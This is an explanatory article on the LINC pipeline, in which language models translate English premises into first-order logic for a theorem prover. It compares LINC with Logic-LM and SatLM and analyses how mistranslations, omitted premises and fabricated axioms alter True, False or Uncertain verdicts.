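# Translating natural language into first-order logic for reasoning with language models: the LINC pipeline and the faithfulness of its formulas

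## First-order logic, theorem provers and two meanings of "faithful"

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When asked whether a conclusion follows from some premises, it usually gives an answer with reasons, but the answer is sometimes wrong, and errors are more likely in long deductions. One way to address this is to have the model only translate the sentences into first-order logic, a formal language in which every formula has an exact meaning, and leave the deduction to a separate program called a theorem prover. The translation process and the resulting formulas are both usually called "formalization". The standard example of this approach is LINC (Logical Inference via Neurosymbolic Computation), which Olausson, Gu and colleagues presented in *LINC* (2023).

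Barring bugs, a prover makes no mistakes in deduction, so most problems with such a system arise in or around the formulas. The formulas may not express what the English does, or they may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers use the word "faithful" in discussing both problems, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

### The task and its three labels

Each problem consists of a few English sentences that serve as premises and one more that serves as the conclusion. The system has to label the conclusion True, False or Uncertain. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) defines True to mean that the conclusion follows from the premises, False that the premises contradict it, and Uncertain that it is neither provable nor refutable. The labels depend only on the premises, so a conclusion that everybody knows to be true still counts as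 Uncertain if the premises neither prove nor refute it.

One such problem, about moths, comes from the dataset that Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues describe in *FOLIO* (2022). Here are three of its premises, with one possible formula for each:

| English | First-order logic | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Cerura vinula is a moth. | Moth(cerura) | The thing named "cerura" is a moth. |
| Moths emerge from cocoons. | ∀x (Moth(x) → EmergesFromCocoon(x)) | For all x, if x is a moth, x emerges from a cocoon. |
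| Some moths are pests. | ∃x (Moth(x) ∧ Pest(x)) | There is an x that is a moth and a pest. |

The name "cerura" stands for one individual. Moth, Pest and EmergesFromCocoon are predicates, which are true or false of individuals. A predicate can take more than one argument, as in Reads(harry, walden). The connectives → and ∧ mean "if … then" and "and". The other common ones are ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ↔ for "if and only if". The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ mean "for all" and "there is".

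Changing one symbol can change a formula's meaning a lot. If ∧ replaced the arrow, the second formula would mean that everything is a moth and emerges from a cocoon. If an arrow replaced ∧, the third would be true if at least one thing were not a moth. Kim and colleagues' list of mistranslations starts with wrong connectives like these and also includes wrong quantifiers, reversed implications and swapped arguments.

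The names and predicates that a formula may use, with the number of arguments each takes, make up its signature. (A signature can also contain functions, such as "the mother of".) English does not fix the signature. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, take the sentence "Every student passed some exam" and write it in several ways, among them these two:

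- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

Both versions are defensible, but the one with PassedSomeExam does not represent individual exams, so it cannot be extended to say which exam a student passed. The predicate's name doesn't help, because a prover treats it as an arbitrary label, and renaming it P1 would not affect the prover's results.

A structure is a fully specified situation, consisting of a non-empty collection of things, a choice of one thing for each name, and, for each predicate, the set of things or pairs of things it is true of. A conclusion C follows from premises P₁, …, Pₙ, or is entailed by them, if C is true in every structure in which all the premises are true. The label is True if the premises entail C, False if they entail ¬C, and Uncertain if they entail neither.

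In the moth problem, the premises entail that Cerura vinula emerges from cocoons, so that conclusion is True. The conclusion that Cerura vinula is a pest is Uncertain, as two structures show. In the first, the only object is cerura, which is a moth, emerges from a cocoon and is a pest. The second contains two moths that emerge from cocoons, cerura and another, and only the other is a pest. All three premises hold in both structures, but the conclusion holds only in the first. The story also has the premise that moths are not butterflies, so "Cerura vinula is a butterfly" would be False.

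The label Uncertain is possible only under the open-world assumption, which treats the premises as a partial description. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises do not prove counts as false, just as a train missing from the timetable does not run. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides versions of its dataset for both assumptions. LINC and related work use the open-world version.

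### Provers, solvers and chains of thought

A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a formula from given formulas. LINC uses Prover9. A common method is to assume the negation of the conclusion and derive consequences until two of them contradict each other. For the moth, the prover would add ¬EmergesFromCocoon(cerura) to the premises. Substituting cerura for x in the rule about cocoons gives Moth(cerura) → EmergesFromCocoon(cerura). Together with the premise Moth(cerura), this yields EmergesFromCocoon(cerura), which contradicts the assumption. Every step applies a fixed rule that another program can check. To give a conclusion C one of three labels, a system looks for a proof of C and a proof of ¬C.

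Finding no proof is a less informative result. First-order logic is only semi-decidable, as Bos notes in *Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?* (2014). A prover with enough time and memory will find a proof if one exists, but may search forever if none does. In practice people set a time limit. They can also run a model builder alongside the prover. This program tries to construct a structure in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, first with one object, then with two, and so on. If it succeeds, no proof exists. Without that check, Uncertain may just mean that the prover ran out of time.

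An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. Brunello and colleagues describe one component that handles the "and", "or" and "not" structure and another that handles a special subject such as linear arithmetic. An SMT solver can also test entailment, because the premises entail C exactly when the premises and ¬C cannot all be true together.

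In chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, a language model writes out its reasoning in English before it answers. Recent reasoning models do this at length, in a reasoning trace that comes before the visible output. The steps may be excellent, but the model produces them by predicting text, and no mechanism rejects an invalid one. Olausson and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The premises said that international students on an F1 visa need a certain kind of work authorization, and that one student, Mike, needs that authorization. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. This reverses the rule, which a prover cannot do.

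A prover can use only the formulas it is given, while a model that reasons in prose can also draw on what words mean and how the world usually works, without first choosing a signature. So it isn't obvious in advance which approach should do better.

### FOLIO and ProofWriter

The experiments mostly use two datasets. FOLIO contains 1,430 conclusions attached to 487 sets of premises. Students and researchers with training in logic wrote all the English and formulas in about 980 hours. They started from random Wikipedia pages for 304 of the sets and from abstract templates for the other 183. The templates were chains of syllogisms such as "All M are P, all S are M", which the annotators filled in with real-life content. A typical problem names the six kinds of wild turkey, rules out five of them for a turkey called Tom, and asks whether Tom is of the sixth kind. LINC reports an average of 5.3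 premises per problem in the part it used. The task is hard for people without training. On the test portion, computer science students familiar with logic reached 96% accuracy, while high school and community college students reached 62%.

Schoelkopf and colleagues ran the expert formulas through an inference engine to confirm that each label follows from them. This check can miss mistranslations because, as Brunello and colleagues point out, formulas can yield the right label and still misrepresent the sentences. Later analyses did find errors in FOLIO's annotations. FOLIO's reviewers also added common-sense premises that the deductions needed, for instance that being located in a place is transitive, which makes the dataset easier for provers than ordinary text would be.

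To create ProofWriter's problems, a program generates facts and rules in a formal language, works out what follows, and turns everything into English with fixed templates. The data therefore include the proofs and their depths. For example, suppose Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. Proving that Charlie is quiet takes three applications of a rule, so the problem has depth 3. General knowledge doesn't help solve it. Olausson and colleagues sampled 360 open-world problems, with 20 of each label at every depth from 0 to 5. The problems had 18.8 premises on average, many of them irrelevant.

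The templates also make translation easy. Brunello and colleagues note that running the templates in reverse could recover the original formulas, and they doubt that such sentences fairly represent how hard free text is to formalize. A high score on ProofWriter therefore shows mainly that a system can make deductions involving many premises. FOLIO is harder to translate, though its sentences are still short and carefully edited.

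### Semantic parsing before language models

The idea of translating English into logic and having a machine do the deduction is much older than language models. The translation step was called semantic parsing. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (Kamath and Das, 2018) traces it from hand-written rules, as in the 1973 system LUNAR, which mapped questions to database queries, to parsers that learned from examples. Zelle and Mooney trained one in 1996 on sentences paired with database queries, and Zettlemoyer and Collins did the same in 2005 with logical expressions. Writing a formula for every training sentence was laborious, so these parsers stayed in narrow domains such as questions about US geography. Other systems accepted open text. Bos and Markert (2005), in *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*, fed the output of a broad-coverage grammar to a prover and got only 30 proofs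 on 800 test pairs. In one pair, the text described a vehicle drifting off a highway and striking a parked truck, but the prover lacked the background knowledge needed to infer that this was a car accident. Nine years later, Bos reported that his system Nutcracker could produce formulas for nearly 98% of examples, yet without added background knowledge it found only 61 proofs on 3,200 pairs, 54 of them correct. Critics blamed the translation, while Bos blamed the missing knowledge, though he granted that producing a formula is no evidence that it is the right one, and that he had no expert formulas to compare with.

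Language models ease both difficulties. They can translate into logic after seeing a few examples, and they have learned a lot about vehicles and highways. But the prover can use that knowledge only if the model writes it as a formula.

### Translation faithfulness and causal faithfulness

Kim and colleagues call a formalization faithful if its formulas preserve the meaning of the premises. This is translation faithfulness, in which the formulas neither add to that meaning nor leave any of it out. Work on explaining models uses the word differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people.

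A narrower version of that second sense is easier to test. An intermediate step is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, so that editing the step changes the answer as it should. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws this as a path from the prompt to the written reasoning to the answer, with no path that bypasses the reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the ideal case as one where the answer is a function of the written step alone, whatever the prompt was. It also explains that a correct step is insufficient evidence of causal faithfulness, because a model can write a perfect chain and still have reached its answer some other way.

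Translation can fail even when the causal link between formulas and verdict holds. In one of LINC's errors, GPT-4 translated the information that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician as NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt). The conclusion was German(HeinrichSchmidt), and because the two predicates are unrelated symbols, Prover9 found no proof. LINC answered Uncertain, but the correct label was True. The verdict still depended completely on the formulas, since it would have been True if the model had used separate predicates for Nazi, German and politician.

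In the reverse case, a model writes flawless formulas for the moth problem but then writes the label itself, without a prover. Olausson and colleagues use this arrangement as a baseline called Scratchpad. The English premises are still in the prompt, so the model may answer from them instead of the formulas. Deleting Moth(cerura) from the formulas should change the label for "Cerura vinula emerges from cocoons" from True to Uncertain. If the model still answers True, its answer did not depend on the translation, even though the translation was faithful. Tafjord and colleagues made a similar criticism of PRover, a 2020 system that assembled proofs for its answers, because the part that answered questions was not guaranteed to agree with the steps of the proof.

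"No more and no less" is harder to apply than the Schmidt example suggests. Another LINC failure concerns a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the statement that Harry read the book *Walden*. The formulas that Olausson and colleagues print lack both Book(Walden), which the text states, and Person(Harry), which it leaves unstated. Person(Harry) is a bridging premise, an unstated assumption that the deduction needs. A strictly literal translator would omit it, and the prover would then return Uncertain where any reader would answer True. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found the same pattern in contracts. Models judged that a conclusion followed, but the solver could not derive it because the formulas lacked the bridging assumptions. Yet when a model formalized a clause about returning materials on request, it added permissions and survival clauses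 that the text did not support. These are fabricated axioms, formulas that the prover receives as premises although the text does not state them. In the extreme case that Kim and colleagues illustrate, the fabricated axiom is the conclusion itself, so the proof is valid but does not show that the conclusion follows from the text.

When a prover computes the verdict, causal faithfulness holds by construction. The prover receives only the formulas, so the English can affect the verdict only through them. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a system much like LINC, states on this basis that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is translation faithfulness, which the prover cannot check.

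The guarantee also doesn't cover how the model came to write the formulas. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, gave three reasoning models scheduling, planning and puzzle problems and told them to write a program and leave the solving to it. In 85% of the reasoning traces, the models did some of the solving anyway, testing and ruling out values before they wrote the program. Most of the programs then computed the answer afresh, so the early solving did not usually determine the result. But a model that already has an answer could choose formulas to suit it, and the prover's verdict alone would not reveal this.

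## How LINC gets from premises to a verdict

LINC uses general-purpose language models without extra training and describes the task only in the prompt. Ordinary software then parses the model's output, runs Prover9 on it and counts the votes. Olausson and colleagues ran LINC with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and with StarCoder+, a much smaller open model.

### The prompt

The prompt starts with a short instruction to translate each premise and the conclusion into first-order logic, so that a theorem prover can determine whether the conclusion follows. The model should use the notation of NLTK (Natural Language Toolkit), a Python library, in which "all x." means ∀x, "exists x." means ∃x, and &, |, - and -> mean ∧, ∨, ¬ and →.

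Eight worked examples come next. Olausson and colleagues picked them by hand from FOLIO's training portion, balanced the labels, and wrote formulas for the conclusions themselves, since the training portion had none. Tags like those in a web page mark off the premises, the conclusion and a solution section. The solution section repeats each English sentence with its formula directly below. In one example, the sentence "A worksheet is either paper or is environment-friendly" has this formula:

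((Paper(Worksheet) & -EnvironmentFriendly(Worksheet)) | (-Paper(Worksheet) & EnvironmentFriendly(Worksheet)))

The formula rules out a worksheet being both, which the English leaves open. Olausson and colleagues put several "either … or" sentences into the examples because models kept translating them in different ways. This didn't fully fix the inconsistency, and they found no consistent pattern in FOLIO's own formulas either.

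The problem to be solved follows the eighth example, with its solution section opened but empty. The model continues the text, and generation stops when it writes the closing tag. LINC uses the same eight examples for ProofWriter too, although ProofWriter's problems have more than three times as many premises. Olausson and colleagues tried no other set of examples and think a better one probably exists.

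The prompt doesn't ask for a list of predicates in advance, so the model defines the signature as it translates. Nothing forces it to reuse a symbol it has already introduced. The prompt also includes the conclusion, which can influence how the model translates the premises.

### Ten samples at temperature 0.8

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To choose one, a program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a token at random using these new probabilities. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%. LINC uses T = 0.8, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, these become about 85% and 15%.

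For each problem, Olausson and colleagues sample ten complete, independent outputs from the same prompt. The outputs can differ in their predicates, their connectives or just a bracket, and each goes through the parser and the prover separately.

### Two questions for the prover

LINC extracts the formulas from the solution section and passes them to Prover9. NLTK includes an interface for this, Garrette and Klein's *Interface to the Prover9 Theorem Prover*. It takes one formula as the goal and a list of others as assumptions, rewrites them in Prover9's notation, and runs the prover with a default limit of 60 seconds. Prover9 returns a code that shows whether it found a proof, ran out of things to try, hit a syntax error in the input, or exceeded its time or memory limit. The interface treats the first two as yes and no and raises an exception for the rest. Olausson and colleagues mention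 three labels and an exception for bad syntax, but don't say whether a search that runs out of time counts as Uncertain or as an error.

The label depends on both the conclusion C and its negation ¬C, but a single call to Prover9 tests only one goal. LINC therefore calls Prover9 twice, according to *Quals LINC*, doctoral student Shaurya Gomber's slides on the paper.

| Proof of C? | Proof of ¬C? | Label |
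|---|---|---|
| yes | no | True |
| no | yes | False |
| no | no | Uncertain |
| yes | yes | none fits, because the premises contradict each other |

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) gives a FOLIO example in which a model checks only one of the two questions. The premises require a deposit of at least a month's rent, which is $2,000 at a place called the Olive Garden. Tom will rent only if the deposit is below $1,500, so the conclusion that he will rent there is False. A small model, Qwen-4B, used a solver to check whether the premises were compatible with Tom not renting. They were, so it answered Uncertain without checking whether they were also compatible with Tom renting, which they are not.

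The last row of the table can occur when a mistranslation makes the premises inconsistent. Every statement follows from inconsistent premises, so a program that tries to prove C first and stops when it finds a proof would answer True, whatever C was.

### A proof by resolution

Suppose the problem is whether Mia passed, given that every student who took logic passed, that Mia is a student and that she took logic. A good sample might look like this:

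| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every student who took logic passed. | all x. ((Student(x) & TookLogic(x)) -> Passed(x)) |
| Mia is a student. | Student(Mia) |
| Mia took logic. | TookLogic(Mia) |
| Mia passed. (conclusion) | Passed(Mia) |

Capitalizing names, as in "Mia", prevents Prover9 from treating them as variables. *Automated Verification Of Role-Based Access Control Policies Constraints Using Prover9* (2015) explains that Prover9 recognizes variables by their first letter, which is a lower-case u, v, w, x, y or z. If a model wrote the book title *Walden* as "walden", Prover9 would treat it as a variable, and Reads(Harry, walden) would mean that Harry reads everything.

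According to *Logic-LM*, Prover9 first converts the formulas into clauses and then applies resolution, a method that Robinson published in 1965. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a simple statement like Student(Mia) or the negation of one. To convert the rule about students, the prover uses the fact that "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B":

¬(Student(x) ∧ TookLogic(x)) ∨ Passed(x)

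"Not both" means that at least one of the two is false, which gives

¬Student(x) ∨ ¬TookLogic(x) ∨ Passed(x)

The prover can now drop the universal quantifier, because it treats every variable in a clause as universally quantified. It replaces an existentially quantified variable with a new name. For example, "Some moths are pests" would become the clauses Moth(c) and Pest(c), where c is a name that occurs nowhere else.

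The other two premises are already clauses. As in the moth proof, the prover adds the negation of the conclusion, so it starts with these four clauses:

1. ¬Student(x) ∨ ¬TookLogic(x) ∨ Passed(x)
2. Student(Mia)
3. TookLogic(Mia)
4. ¬Passed(Mia)

Resolution combines two clauses when one contains a statement L and the other contains ¬L. From A ∨ L and B ∨ ¬L it infers A ∨ B. This is valid because L is either true or false. If L is false, the first clause requires A, and if L is true, the second requires B. When the clauses contain variables, the prover looks for a substitution that makes the two statements match. Here it can substitute Mia for x, and three steps are enough:

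5. ¬Student(Mia) ∨ ¬TookLogic(Mia), from 1 and 4
6. ¬TookLogic(Mia), from 2 and 5
7. the empty clause, from 3 and 6

The empty clause has no alternatives, so it cannot be true. The four starting clauses therefore cannot all be true, and the premises entail that Mia passed. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) notes that Prover9 ends every successful proof with the empty clause, printed as $F for "false".

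For the other question, whether the premises entail that Mia did not pass, the prover replaces clause 4 with Passed(Mia). It can derive a few clauses, such as ¬TookLogic(Mia) ∨ Passed(Mia), but no clause contains ¬Passed, so nothing can cancel Passed(Mia). The prover runs out of new clauses without reaching a contradiction. Because it has proved the conclusion but not its negation, the sample's label is True.

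### A mismatched predicate and a stray bracket

Suppose another sample has the same rule, with TookLogic(x), but translates "Mia took logic" as Took(Mia, Logic). Clauses 1, 2 and 4 are unchanged, so the prover again derives ¬TookLogic(Mia), but now there is no TookLogic(Mia) to cancel it. Took(Mia, Logic) can't be used instead because the prover treats Took and TookLogic as unrelated symbols, and no clause contains ¬Took. The prover finds no proof that Mia passed and none that she didn't, so the label is Uncertain.

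Given these formulas, Uncertain is the correct answer. They are all true if Mia is a student, Took(Mia, Logic) holds, TookLogic is true of nobody, and Mia failed. Adding all x. (Took(x, Logic) -> TookLogic(x)) would restore the proof. Each translation is acceptable by itself, so someone comparing the formulas with the English one sentence at a time could easily miss the problem. GPT-3.5 made this kind of mistake in LINC when it wrote FourSides(x) in one premise about squares and FourSided(x) in the next.

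A third kind of sample uses the right predicates throughout but has an extra closing bracket in the rule. This causes an error, and the whole sample is lost even though its other formulas are fine. A more common error is using the same symbol with different numbers of arguments. In a problem about students who love summer, one formula contained Summer(x), which makes Summer a predicate, and another contained Loves(x, Summer), which makes it a name. Prover9 rejected the input and listed the two uses.

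That check would have caught the mismatch in Mia's case if the model had written Took(x) in the rule and Took(Mia, Logic) in the fact. But the model used a different predicate name in each, so the formulas run without an error and the sample adds a wrong answer to the vote.

### Counting the votes

LINC's answer is the most common label among the ten samples. If five samples come out True, three have the mismatch and come out Uncertain, and two have syntax errors, the answer is True.

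In Olausson and colleagues' overview of the method, LINC discards samples with syntax errors before the vote. This makes no difference here, but it would change the answer from Error to True if three samples gave True, two gave Uncertain and five had errors. The pipeline therefore fails only if all ten samples fail. That happened to GPT-4 on two FOLIO problems, where every sample used some symbol with inconsistent numbers of arguments.

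If two labels tie, for example with four samples each for True and Uncertain, LINC takes whichever label appeared first among the samples. Because the samples are independent draws from the same prompt, either label is equally likely to be chosen.

The vote counts only labels, so samples with different formulas can support the same verdict. One sample might use TookLogic(x) throughout and another Took(x, Logic) throughout, and both would count towards True. Someone who wants to check a verdict therefore has to choose among the samples that produced it. The vote also can't detect a shared mistake. If six of the ten samples had contained the mismatch, LINC would have answered Uncertain with no indication of an error.

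### The three baselines

Olausson and colleagues compare LINC with three procedures in which the model chooses the label itself. All of them use the same eight example problems, the same temperature and a vote over ten samples. They differ in the solution section of the examples, and therefore in what the model writes for a new problem.

In the Naïve baseline, the solution section contains only the label, and the model answers directly. In Scratchpad, it contains the same pairs of sentences and formulas as in LINC, followed by the label. No program reads these formulas, so a missing bracket has no consequences, and a model that wrote both TookLogic and Took could still answer that Mia passed. LINC and Scratchpad differ in whether the prover or the model does the deduction, so comparing them shows what the prover contributes.

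In the chain-of-thought baseline, the solution section starts with "Let's think step by step", followed by reasoning in English and then the label. Olausson and colleagues wrote these chains by hand, and the one for the worksheet problem shows that prose can skip a step. The other premises are that paper is woodware, woodware is dispensable, and dispensable things are environment-friendly. The question is whether a worksheet is not dispensable. According to the chain, the worksheet is dispensable if it is paper, but we can't tell if it is environment-friendly, so the answer is Uncertain. The label is right, but the chain leaves out that a paper worksheet would also be environment-friendly, which makes the paper case impossible on the formula's exclusive reading of "either".

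### Logic-LM: several solvers and a repair loop

*Logic-LM* divides the work the same way, but the model is prompted to write a signature first, which lists the predicates it will use with an English gloss for each. It then writes the formulas, each beside its English sentence. If TookLogic(x) is on the list, the model can copy it when it gets to the sentence about Mia. This helps only if the model follows the list. In the problem about wild turkeys, GPT-4 wrote WildTurkey(eastern) in one formula and EasternWildTurkey(x) in another.

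Logic-LM also uses a different solver for each type of problem. It uses Prover9 for FOLIO and Pyke, a program that applies if-then rules to a store of facts, for ProofWriter. For puzzles about the order of objects, such as five books on a shelf, the model writes constraints for a Python package that searches the possible arrangements. Questions from the US law school admission test go to Z3. A last component turns the solver's output into an answer. For FOLIO this is a fixed mapping, since the prover returns entailment, contradiction or neither. For a puzzle, the component may have to turn a list of positions into a statement such as "the convertible is the oldest car".

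LINC samples ten times and relies on enough of the samples running, while Logic-LM generates one output at temperature 0 and tries to repair it. If the solver reports an error, the model receives its faulty formulas, the error message and some examples of common errors with their corrections. One common error is a variable without a quantifier, as in Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9. The loop continues until the solver reports no errors or the system reaches a maximum number of attempts.

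This kind of repair could fix the stray bracket in Mia's problem, but it would not fix the mismatched predicate, because Prover9 runs those formulas without an error.

If the formulas still don't run, Logic-LM falls back on chain of thought. It therefore always gives an answer, but not every answer is guaranteed to depend on the formulas. To understand why it gave an answer, a reader first has to find out whether it used the formulas or chain of thought.

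### SatLM: constraints, arithmetic and two warning signs

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a single solver, Z3, for logic puzzles, questions about family relations and school mathematics. The model writes constraints in a notation close to Python, with the English sentences as comments, and a small program converts them into Z3's input. Suppose two numbers add up to 3 and differ by 1, and the task is to find the larger number minus 2. The model writes x + y = 3, x − y = 1 and the expression x − 2. Z3 finds that x is 2 and y is 1, so the answer is 0.

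Ye and colleagues contrast this with a model that writes a program to compute the answer. That model must work out the order of the steps, for example by rearranging the equations to isolate x. A model that writes constraints only has to state the problem, and the solver finds the steps. LINC has the same advantage over chain of thought, because the formulas about Mia include no instructions for combining them.

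SatLM's solver can also return two warnings that an ordinary program would not. If the constraints conflict, as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do, it reports that they have no solution. If they allow several answers, it reports that they are ambiguous. In one problem, three numbers add up to 500, the first is 200 and the second is twice the third. The model introduced a variable for the total but never set it to 500, so Z3 found many solutions and SatLM gave no answer. Ye and colleagues suggest sending such cases back to the model for correction, but SatLM makes only one attempt.

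These warnings don't appear when a mistake leaves exactly one solution. In another problem, Martin rings a small bell four times more than a third as often as a big bell, and rings the two bells 52 times in total. The model multiplied by 4 where it should have added 4. He rings the big bell 36 times, but the only solution to the model's equations is about 22.3.

LINC could adopt the check for conflicting constraints, which would catch premises that prove both C and ¬C. The check for ambiguity is harder to transfer. A mathematics problem should have one answer, so if the formulas allow several, the translation has probably lost something. But in LINC's open-world problems, Uncertain is a legitimate label. (Ye and colleagues used the closed-world version of ProofWriter, which has no such label.) When LINC's prover can prove neither Passed(Mia) nor its negation, the result doesn't show whether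 the text left the question open or the translation lost the connection.

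## What can be proved about such a pipeline

Uncertain is the least informative of the three labels. True and False come with a guarantee if every premise formula is true whenever its sentence is true, and the conclusion formula means exactly what the conclusion sentence means. In that case, if the prover proves the conclusion formula, the conclusion follows from the text.

In any situation where all the premise sentences are true, the premise formulas are also true. The prover's rules are sound, meaning that they derive only true formulas from true formulas, so the conclusion formula is true in that situation, and therefore so is the conclusion sentence. Since this holds in every such situation, the premises entail the conclusion. Replacing C with ¬C gives the same guarantee for the label False.

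Soundness is the only property of the prover that this argument uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness above completeness, the ability to prove everything that follows. An unsound prover can derive false conclusions from true information, whereas an incomplete one misses some conclusions. Olausson and colleagues accordingly claim only that LINC's deductions are "correct with respect to the semantics of the intermediate representation", meaning the formulas.

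A translation can lose information without breaking the guarantee. If a model translates "Tom is a black cat" as Cat(tom), the formula is true whenever the sentence is, and whatever the prover derives from it also follows from the sentence. The guarantee fails if a premise formula adds information that its sentence doesn't contain, or if the conclusion formula differs in meaning from its sentence.

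### Signature, labelling and theory

Whether a formula is true in a situation depends on what its symbols mean, and the formula alone doesn't settle that. Brunello and colleagues formalize "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" as

Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B)

and point out that nothing in the formula makes Cube(x) mean "x is a cube" rather than "x is a room". Since the prover ignores what the names suggest, it has no way of telling that a cube is not a tetrahedron.

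Their October 2026 survey therefore defines a formalization relative to three things:

- The signature lists the symbols and the number of arguments each takes.
- The labelling gives the symbols their meanings in ordinary language, such as "x is a cube" for Cube(x).
- The background theory is a set of formulas, possibly empty, for general facts such as ∀x (Cube(x) → ¬Tet(x)).

A formula represents a text if it is true exactly when the text is true, given the meanings in the labelling and the constraints in the theory. This is stricter than what the guarantee for True and False requires, since that guarantee allows premise formulas to be weaker than their sentences.

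The theory can affect the verdict. For the conclusion "B is a cube", the prover returns Uncertain when given only the formula above, and False when also given the rule that no cube is a tetrahedron.

The choice of signature matters too. Brunello and colleagues give a third version of "Every student passed some exam", besides the two that appeared earlier:

| Formula | What its signature cannot express |
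|---|---|
| ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)) | which exam a student passed, or with what grade |
| ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) | the grade |
| ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g))) | neither of these is a problem |

All three can be correct, each relative to its own signature and labelling. Without further information there is no reason to prefer one, but if the next sentence of the text mentions a grade, only the last works. Problems arise when a model mixes them, because a prover can't derive PassedSomeExam(x) from Passed(x, y) unless the theory contains a formula that connects the two, such as ∀x (PassedSomeExam(x) ↔ ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))). A formula of this kind would also have repaired the mismatch between Took and TookLogic in Mia's problem.

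Most systems, LINC included, produce only the formulas. These determine the signature, but the labelling is only implicit in the symbol names and the accompanying English sentences. LINC's format also has no place for a theory, since every formula belongs to a sentence of the problem. Logic-LM comes closer to the definition, because its list of predicates with English glosses is a signature with a labelling.

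A separate theory would also be a good place for bridging premises such as Person(Harry). The verdict would then be that the conclusion follows from the text together with the theory, and a reader could judge the theory's assumptions separately. If a model instead puts Person(Harry) among the premises translated from the text, the proof is the same, but the reader can't easily see that it depends on an assumption that isn't stated in the text.

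### How translation errors change the verdict

Adding a premise cannot make a provable conclusion unprovable, because a proof doesn't have to use every premise. It follows that removing a premise cannot make an unprovable conclusion provable. Weakening a premise cannot do so either, because the prover could have derived the weaker formula from the original. These facts determine how each kind of error can affect what is provable. The examples below use the text "All cats are animals. Tom is a cat." The correct formulas are ∀x (Cat(x) → Animal(x)) and Cat(tom).

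| Error | What the prover receives | Conclusion | Correct label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | only ∀x (Cat(x) → Animal(x)) | Tom is an animal. | True | Uncertain |
| Fabrication | the correct formulas and ∀x (Cat(x) → Friendly(x)) | Tom is friendly. | Uncertain | True |
| Contradiction | the correct formulas and ¬Cat(tom) | Tom is friendly. | Uncertain | proofs of both C and ¬C |

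If the conclusion formula is correct and the text doesn't contradict itself, missing or weakened premises can only change a verdict from True or False to Uncertain. One of LINC's failures with GPT-4 concerned Barutin Cove, which is on the coast of Snow Island in Antarctica and is named after a Bulgarian settlement. The conclusion was that Antarctica has a cove named after a place in Bulgaria. Olausson and colleagues explain that the formulas never state that Barutin Cove is a cove, which the prover can't infer from the name "BarutinCove". The formulas they print also place the cove *On* Snow Island, while the location rule and the conclusion use *In*. Either gap alone would have made the verdict Uncertain. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4's formulas often lost information but rarely added any. This fits LINC's results on FOLIO, where its True and False verdicts were mostly right but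 it gave too few of them.

A fabricated axiom can turn Uncertain into True or False. By itself it can't turn True into False, because the original proof still works. If it also makes the negation provable, the formulas are contradictory. Any conclusion can be made provable by adding it as an axiom, which Kim and colleagues observed in some of GPT-5's output.

The effect of a translation mistake depends on whether it makes the formula stronger or weaker, which isn't always obvious from the type of mistake. Kim and colleagues classify a dropped condition as an omission, for example when a model writes ∀x Passed(x) for "Everyone who took logic passed." This formula is stronger than the sentence because it also covers people who never took logic, so it has the same effect as a fabricated axiom. If the text mentions Bob but doesn't say whether he took logic, the prover will still prove that he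 passed.

A mistake in scope can have the opposite effect. Suppose the text says that the show stops if anyone complains. A formula meaning that the show stops if *everyone* complains is weaker, so using it can make some conclusions unprovable but can't make new ones provable.

Some mistranslations are neither stronger nor weaker than the original. If a model reverses "if A then B", the formulas lose that rule and gain "if B then A", and any label can change into any other. For example, suppose the text states that exactly one of two lamps is on, and that if the left lamp is on, so is the right one. It follows that the right lamp is on. With the rule reversed, it follows that only the left lamp is on, so the label for "The right lamp is on" changes from True to False.

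Even if the premises are translated correctly, the verdict can still be wrong if the conclusion is mistranslated. In one FOLIO problem that Olausson and colleagues examined, the conclusion is that if Yuri is not an American basketball player, then he is a basketball player. In some of its outputs, GPT-4 translated this as ¬American(Yuri) ∧ BasketballPlayer(Yuri). If the premises stated that Yuri was an American basketball player, the sentence would be true, but the prover would refute the formula and return False.

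GPT-3.5 made a related mistake in a problem about airports. The text states that Susan flies to LGA, a New York airport, and that departure and arrival can't be at the same airport. The conclusion, that Susan flies *from* LGA, is therefore False. GPT-3.5 wrote Flies(Susan, LGA) both for the premise and for the conclusion, so the conclusion follows in one step. (Olausson and colleagues give the prover's answer as Uncertain, but for the formulas they print it would be True, so there is probably a misprint.)

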